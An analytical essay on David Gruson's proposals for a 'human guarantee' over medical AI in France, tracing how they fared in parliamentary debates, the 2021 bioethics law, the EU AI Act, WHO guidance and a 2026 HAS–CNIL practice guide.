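The comparison with organs is weaker, because a donor is dead and a surgeon uses the organ once, while a living person's data can circulate for decades. The working group itself reported that it is difficult or even impossible in practice to ensure that nobody can be identified by cross-referencing supposedly anonymous data. It also discussed the danger that insurers would use health data to select customers. It set out case-by-case consent as the alternative, but thought the platform could hardly work without some appeal to the public interest.

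The group added that presumed consent would need an act of Parliament. Gruson's count of two changes therefore covers his rules for AI in care but leaves out presumed consent, which he described to the deputies as the priority for supplying the new platform with data.

### Source code

In 2018 some campaigners wanted developers to publish the code of their algorithms. Gruson thought this idea was confused and dangerous. A company that had spent several million euros on a diagnostic tool would have to give it away, and he expected less ethical competitors to take it. Publication would also not help patients, who can't read code.

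Gruson offered the deputies a comparison from his time as a hospital director. Before a hospital buys an MRI scanner, it makes sure the manufacturer has done the technical checks, and afterwards it monitors how well the scanner performs. Similarly, the producer of an AI system would check the code, and the users would check the quality of the data and the results. In 2019 he used a simpler comparison, saying that he didn't really know how his car worked but could tell when it wasn't working.

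That comparison suits a breakdown better than a diagnosis, because a driver notices at once when the engine stops, whereas a wrong diagnosis can look exactly like a right one. The best reply to Gruson is that independent experts could inspect an algorithm in confidence, without its code being published, much as regulators examine a drug on behalf of patients who couldn't follow the chemistry. Serge Uzan, vice-president of the French medical council, argued for something similar in a personal capacity at the 2019 hearing. He told the Assemblée nationale that algorithms were sometimes riddled with biases and that many were black boxes. He said most doctors couldn't explain them to patients, so someone had to certify them beforehand.

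Gruson was not far from this position. At the same hearing he said that checks before an algorithm went on sale should cover the computer system itself and test whether anyone could explain its results. The remaining dispute is mainly over who does the checking, and here Uzan's comparison with medicines is the stronger argument, because a producer has an interest in passing its own product. In Gruson's favour, the code of a machine-learning system reveals little without the data that trained it, so campaigners might learn less than they expect from its publication.

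### Liability when an algorithm causes harm

Gruson saw no need for a new French law on compensation. He told the Assemblée nationale that if an algorithm or a robot causes harm in ordinary use, the user (the independent doctor or the hospital) is liable. If the product malfunctions, a 1998 law on defective products makes the producer liable. The European ruling on medical software supported his view that this law covers algorithms.

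He found one gap, which concerns algorithms that keep learning after they are sold. The 1998 law exempts producers from liability if nobody could have foreseen the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time of sale, a defence lawyers call development risk. Such an algorithm may change so much that its producer can plead this defence, and the injured patient might then receive no compensation. The gap does not affect algorithms that producers freeze before sale.

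The defence might fail even for a system that keeps learning. A producer who sells a product designed to change can hardly call the change unforeseeable, although the particular error may have been. Gruson thought a special French regime would put French developers at a disadvantage. He wanted Europe to create a no-fault scheme that would compensate victims without requiring them to prove that anyone had done wrong. Insurers and perhaps governments would pay into it, and Europe would adjust the terms as claims came in.

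Waiting for Europe to act was easier to defend while there were no known victims. The working group was more concerned about harm than Gruson was at the hearing, and considered it "not at all theoretical" and likely to grow. Like him, though, it saw no urgent need to act in the bioethics law.

The human guarantee doesn't settle who is liable. Allouche interviewed seven designers of AI tools and health professionals, and concluded that the principle was insufficient on this point. It may even make the doctor's position worse. Under the rules as Gruson described them, a doctor who follows a bad proposal from an algorithm that is working normally is already liable. A law that names humans as the safeguard gives the producer another reason to argue that the doctor should have caught the mistake.

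## How the book was received and what became of its proposals

Gruson's essay seems to have drawn little published comment. The human guarantee, which he was promoting at the same time, received much more attention. Over the next eight years, Parliament debated it, the World Health Organization borrowed it, and an oncologist used it as the title of a novel.

The only review of the essay that is easy to find is in Le Quotidien du Médecin, a newspaper for doctors. It briefly describes the book's topics and raises no objections, but it doesn't report what doctors thought of the book. Les libraires has no customer comments on it, though readers interested in French health policy are unlikely to leave them at a Canadian bookshop. Print journals may well have reviewed the book too.

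People who wrote about the principle of a "human guarantee" tended to consult Gruson himself. In *Vers la régulation de l'intelligence artificielle par la garantie humaine*, a law journal interview, he explains where the principle came from and how it would apply. Allouche, who also spoke to him, traces the principle to Gruson's novel rather than to the essay.

### What came before the book

The order of events limits how much credit the essay can take:

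- 2017: Gruson launches Ethik-IA, which proposes a human guarantee (this is Allouche's dating).
- February or March 2018: Ethik-IA publishes its five keys.
- September 2018: the CCNE recommends the principle in its opinion 129.
- 23 October 2018: Gruson answers deputies' questions at the Assemblée nationale.
- October to December 2018: the essay comes out.
- September 2019: Gruson returns to the Assemblée, this time before the committee examining the bioethics bill.

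The book can't have inspired the CCNE's opinion, which came first. It may have just gone on sale when deputies heard Gruson in October, but by then his proposal was at least seven months old. The September 2019 hearing came after the book, but the Assemblée nationale's record introduced him by his affiliation with Ethik-IA and his academic posts, without mentioning the essay. He would probably have had the same access to Parliament without writing the book, which can at most have brought his ideas to readers who don't follow committee hearings.

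The CCNE also changed the idea when it adopted it. According to Allouche, the CCNE's opinion 129 recommended human supervision of every use of digital technology in health, which covers far more than AI. It also recommended that anyone who wants it have access, at any time, to a person who can pass on the information about their care. Someone who can read out a patient's file would satisfy that wording, but Gruson had wanted a second medical opinion, which requires a doctor to look at the case again.

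Opinion 130, in May 2019, was more technical. The CCNE wanted humans to check that the data were of good quality, that the algorithm suited the question, and that its results held up on separate data. It reasoned that people tend to think of computer analyses as objective and infallible and so trust them too much, which is close to Gruson's own worry about doctors.

### Article 11 in Parliament

Before the government addressed AI in article 11 of its bioethics bill, its advisers had offered several ways to keep humans in charge. The Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills, suggested using the existing offence of practising medicine illegally to forbid any diagnosis by AI without a doctor. In July 2019 the CNIL, the data-protection authority, asked whether it might be better for humans to intervene on series of decisions than on each one, an idea close to the thinking behind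 Gruson's colleges. The CNIL also wanted doctors to tell patients about the algorithm before using it, because patients have a right to take part in decisions about their care.

Deputies and senators then rewrote the article repeatedly. Allouche compares the first four versions, and the last row of the table gives the law as enacted.

| Version | When the patient learns of the algorithm | Main human control | Names the human guarantee? |
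|---|---|---|---|
| Assemblée, October 2019 | With the results | A health professional takes part in adjusting the settings for a patient | No |
| Senate, February 2020 | Beforehand, unless an emergency or some other obstacle prevents it | No medical decision may rest on an algorithm alone | No |
| Assemblée, July 2020 | Beforehand | A health professional decides whether to use the algorithm | No |
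| Senate, February 2021 | Beforehand | No medical decision may rest on an algorithm alone | Yes |
| Law of 2 August 2021 | The patient must "have been informed" | A health professional decides whether to use the algorithm | No |

The phrase "garantie humaine" entered the bill late, through an amendment by the senator Alain Milon that the government supported. The Senate's wording made the manufacturer mainly responsible for applying the principle, as part of putting the product on the market, although Gruson's second opinions and colleges both depend on people who use the algorithm. Allouche understandably found the role of human supervision in this version ambiguous.

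The final law contains neither the phrase nor the ban on decisions based on an algorithm alone. One amendment in the Assemblée nationale was expressly intended to remove that ban. It also limited the article to medical devices, as the final law does.

### What Gruson got from the 2021 law

Gruson got one of the two changes he had asked for, a duty to inform patients about the use of AI. Article L. 4001-3 of the public health code, created by the 2021 law, requires health professionals who use a medical device containing a machine-learning algorithm to make sure that the patient has been informed of its use and is told of any resulting interpretation. The enacted text omits the later drafts' "au préalable" (beforehand), but "has been informed" still suggests that the patient should be told first. HAS now tells patients that professionals must inform them when using AI in their care.

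The failure of Gruson's other request perhaps made little difference to individual decisions. As Allouche points out, a French law of 1978 already forbade decisions with legal effects that rested only on automated processing. She adds that the law doesn't expressly forbid a diagnosis by AI alone, so the Senate's sentence would have closed a fairly small gap.

More was lost from the book's proposal for supervision over time. Article L. 4001-3 does not require a hospital to review a sample of files, set up a college or arrange a second opinion. It does give professionals access to the patient's data and the algorithm's results, which a college would need. A hospital can therefore comply with the article without ever checking whether its algorithm is getting worse.

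Parliament also added a requirement that designers make sure users can get an explanation of how the algorithm works. Gruson distrusted this idea, and in 2021 he gave Allouche three objections to making it a legal standard. First, listing every step in a learning system's reasoning would take absurdly long, if it were possible at all. Second, a decision can be explicable and still wrong, as when an AI sacrifices one group of people in an epidemic to protect the rest. Third, medicine often advances before anyone can explain why a treatment works, so a strict rule might have stopped Pasteur from developing his vaccines.

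The epidemic example shows that explanation isn't enough, but it doesn't show that patients can do without it. The Pasteur example is better, but it supports testing. Doctors can reasonably use a vaccine they don't fully understand once trials show that it works, and the same goes for an algorithm. The example also fits poorly with Gruson's 2019 testimony, in which he wanted checks before sale to include whether anyone could explain the results. Perhaps he accepted explanation as one test among several and objected only to an absolute legal duty to explain.

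### Did the European Union copy the idea?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, goes further than the French law. Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of a possible tendency to rely on it "automatiquement ou excessivement", in the words of the regulation as Santiago and Le Coz quote it in *Confiance excessive dans les chatbots génératifs, l'indépendance du médecin est-elle en péril*. Article L. 4001-3 does not mention this tendency, which is almost exactly the one Gruson describes with his button-pusher.

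The 2024 regulation's rules for AI in medical devices are not due to apply until August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

Allouche presents the draft of article 14, from April 2021, as bringing the human guarantee into European law. The resemblance is clear, and the dates fit. But her account relies partly on Gruson and on Ethik-IA's own documents, and neither is a neutral source on Ethik-IA's influence. Human oversight was also an established idea in Brussels by then. The EU's data-protection regulation of 2016 already gave people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, and in 2019 the Commission's expert group on AI put "human agency and oversight" first on its list of requirements.

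The contents of Ethik-IA's proposal and Article 14 also differ. Allouche notes that the proposal did not include the power to interrupt the AI at any time. Article 14 does not include the proposal's colleges, second medical opinion or duty to tell patients. French campaigners may have contributed to a discussion that was already well under way, but the evidence doesn't show that they started it.

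Gruson's proposals are more likely to have directly influenced the World Health Organization. Its June 2021 guidance on AI in health recommends "human warranty", with points of human supervision before and after an algorithm goes into use. English speakers don't normally call supervision a warranty, so the phrase looks very much like a translation of *garantie humaine*.

### The missing results from the colleges

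According to Allouche, HAS included the human guarantee in October 2020 in the self-assessment form that makers of AI medical devices complete before seeking reimbursement. This gave companies a practical reason to think about supervision before the bioethics law passed. The form describes what a company intends to do, so someone else has to check whether it works.

The colleges were supposed to find that out, but published results from a working college are hard to find. A useful report would give the number of files the college's members read, the errors they found, and what the producer changed afterwards. Without this information, we can't tell whether the colleges catch errors that ordinary hospital meetings would miss, or whether they are worth the time of the doctors who sit on them. The colleges are still mainly a proposal in Allouche's thesis.

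One of the people she interviewed suggested a rather good variation on it, in which each hospital group would have a unit that staff could call with doubts and that would regularly test every system with invented patients. Because the testers would know the right answer in advance, they wouldn't have to wait months for a missed tumour to appear. They could also invent as many rare cases as they liked, including the kinds that a small random sample tends to leave out. But invented patients may be tidier than real ones, so the unit would still need some real files.

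### The guide of November 2026

Gruson had wanted HAS to supply practical guidance, and eight years later it did. Egora's *IA en santé : la HAS et la Cnil publient un guide de bonnes pratiques* (Frapin, 2026) reports that HAS and the CNIL adopted a joint guide on 18 November 2026. They published it on 27 November. The guide covers hospitals and independent practices, and its eleven sheets cover the stages from choosing a tool to retiring it. The CNIL's *IA en contexte de soins* states that the aim is to help professionals use AI lawfully and safely to meet the real needs of patients and staff.

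Teston (2026) explains in Buzz-esanté's *IA en santé* that the guide restates existing duties and adds recommendations but creates no new obligations. Gruson had asked for this kind of light regulation. The guide also covers everyday products such as software that transcribes consultations, whether or not they count as medical devices, so its scope is wider than that of article L. 4001-3.

The authorities are also close to Gruson on consent. He never asked for a separate signature for the software, and Teston reports that the guide sets no general duty to obtain specific consent each time a professional uses AI, for example to read a scan. HAS and the CNIL do recommend informing patients and getting their agreement before making voice or video recordings or taking photographs.

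Gruson and the HAS and CNIL guidance differ on human supervision. According to Loupia (2026), in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*, an independent doctor must check that a tool has its CE mark, learn to use it and validate every decision made with its help. Gruson wanted humans to step in only at critical points. The two positions can coexist, because validating a final decision is less work than checking each step behind it. But universal validation is also the easiest rule to satisfy for a doctor who approves decisions without examining them.

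HAS's February 2026 consultation draft, *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle en contexte de soins*, had separate chapters on human control and on recording how professionals use AI. The final guide also covers record-keeping and incidents. Such records could show whether a doctor ever rejects the AI's proposals, and a hospital that reviewed them would have the beginnings of a college. A doctor working alone has nobody else to review them. For organisations with few resources, HAS and the CNIL suggest relying on published studies, other users' experience or partnerships with hospitals and research teams, which seems more realistic than a college in every practice.

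### "Necessary but insufficient"

Allouche, a sympathetic critic who thanks Gruson in her acknowledgements as someone who inspires vocations, offers the most detailed criticism of the human guarantee. She concludes that his principle is necessary but insufficient. Her evidence is thin. She says she conducted seven interviews, but her discussion refers to nine participants. They were designers and health professionals, and none were patients. Only two had heard of the human guarantee, one of them because he often talked with Gruson. The interviews are therefore more useful for the objections they raise than as a survey of French medicine.

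Liability worried the participants most. All seven who raised it thought a designer could be liable for a medical error involving the tool, and they were just as firm that the doctor would be liable. One developer nevertheless said that for developers the human guarantee was, roughly speaking, the doctor.

The best reply to the complaint that the guarantee doesn't settle who pays is that other rules can cover liability. A health professional in the study treated liability as a separate matter, and French lawmakers similarly considered that existing rules already covered it. This reply doesn't address the developer's remark, which suggests that companies could use the guarantee to leave doctors with the blame even if the liability rules stay the same.

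Other participants doubted that a doctor could supervise an algorithm at all. One pointed out that the principle doesn't ensure that doctors understand the tools, and thought it unrealistic to add much more to their training. The same person described prescription software that warns about every trivial drug interaction, so that tired doctors click through all the warnings, and questioned whether a surgeon is a reliable guarantor if changing the layout of the same information changes the surgeon's decision.

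These objections weaken the case for approval by a single doctor more than the case for Gruson's colleges. A panel can review a few cases without the pressure of a full waiting room, and it can give the same file to several members to see whether they agree. Fewer, better-chosen checks would also help with the problem of tired doctors. Gruson made modest claims for the principle. He compared it to democracy, the worst system apart from all the others, and described it to Allouche as a necessarily unsatisfactory passage between two dangers. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect supervision, but evidence that the colleges work would make it stronger.

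Jean-Emmanuel Bibault, an oncologist who specialises in medical AI, was blunter in October 2026. The headline of What's Up Doc's *« La garantie humaine n'est pas la solution »* (2026) quotes him as saying that the human guarantee is not the solution. The occasion was his first novel, *La Garantie Humaine*, about a society controlled by AI. It is unclear from the headline whether he meant hospitals or the government of that imaginary society, so it would be a mistake to treat the remark as a refutation of Gruson.

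Allouche raises a harder objection when she asks why the doctor should make the final decision if the AI performs better. One hospital professor she interviewed would keep using a tool that was right in 98% of cases, even if it made serious errors in the other 2%, because of the benefit to everyone else.

Even if the professor is right, somebody still has to find out who is in the 2% and whether the share is growing, and a doctor's veto over each case is a poor way to do it. To do it, a college needs to learn what happened to patients afterwards and spot the groups for whom the algorithm keeps failing. It doesn't need to be more accurate than the algorithm on the average patient. As medical AI improves, the case for having a doctor approve every proposal weakens, but the case for reviewing results remains.
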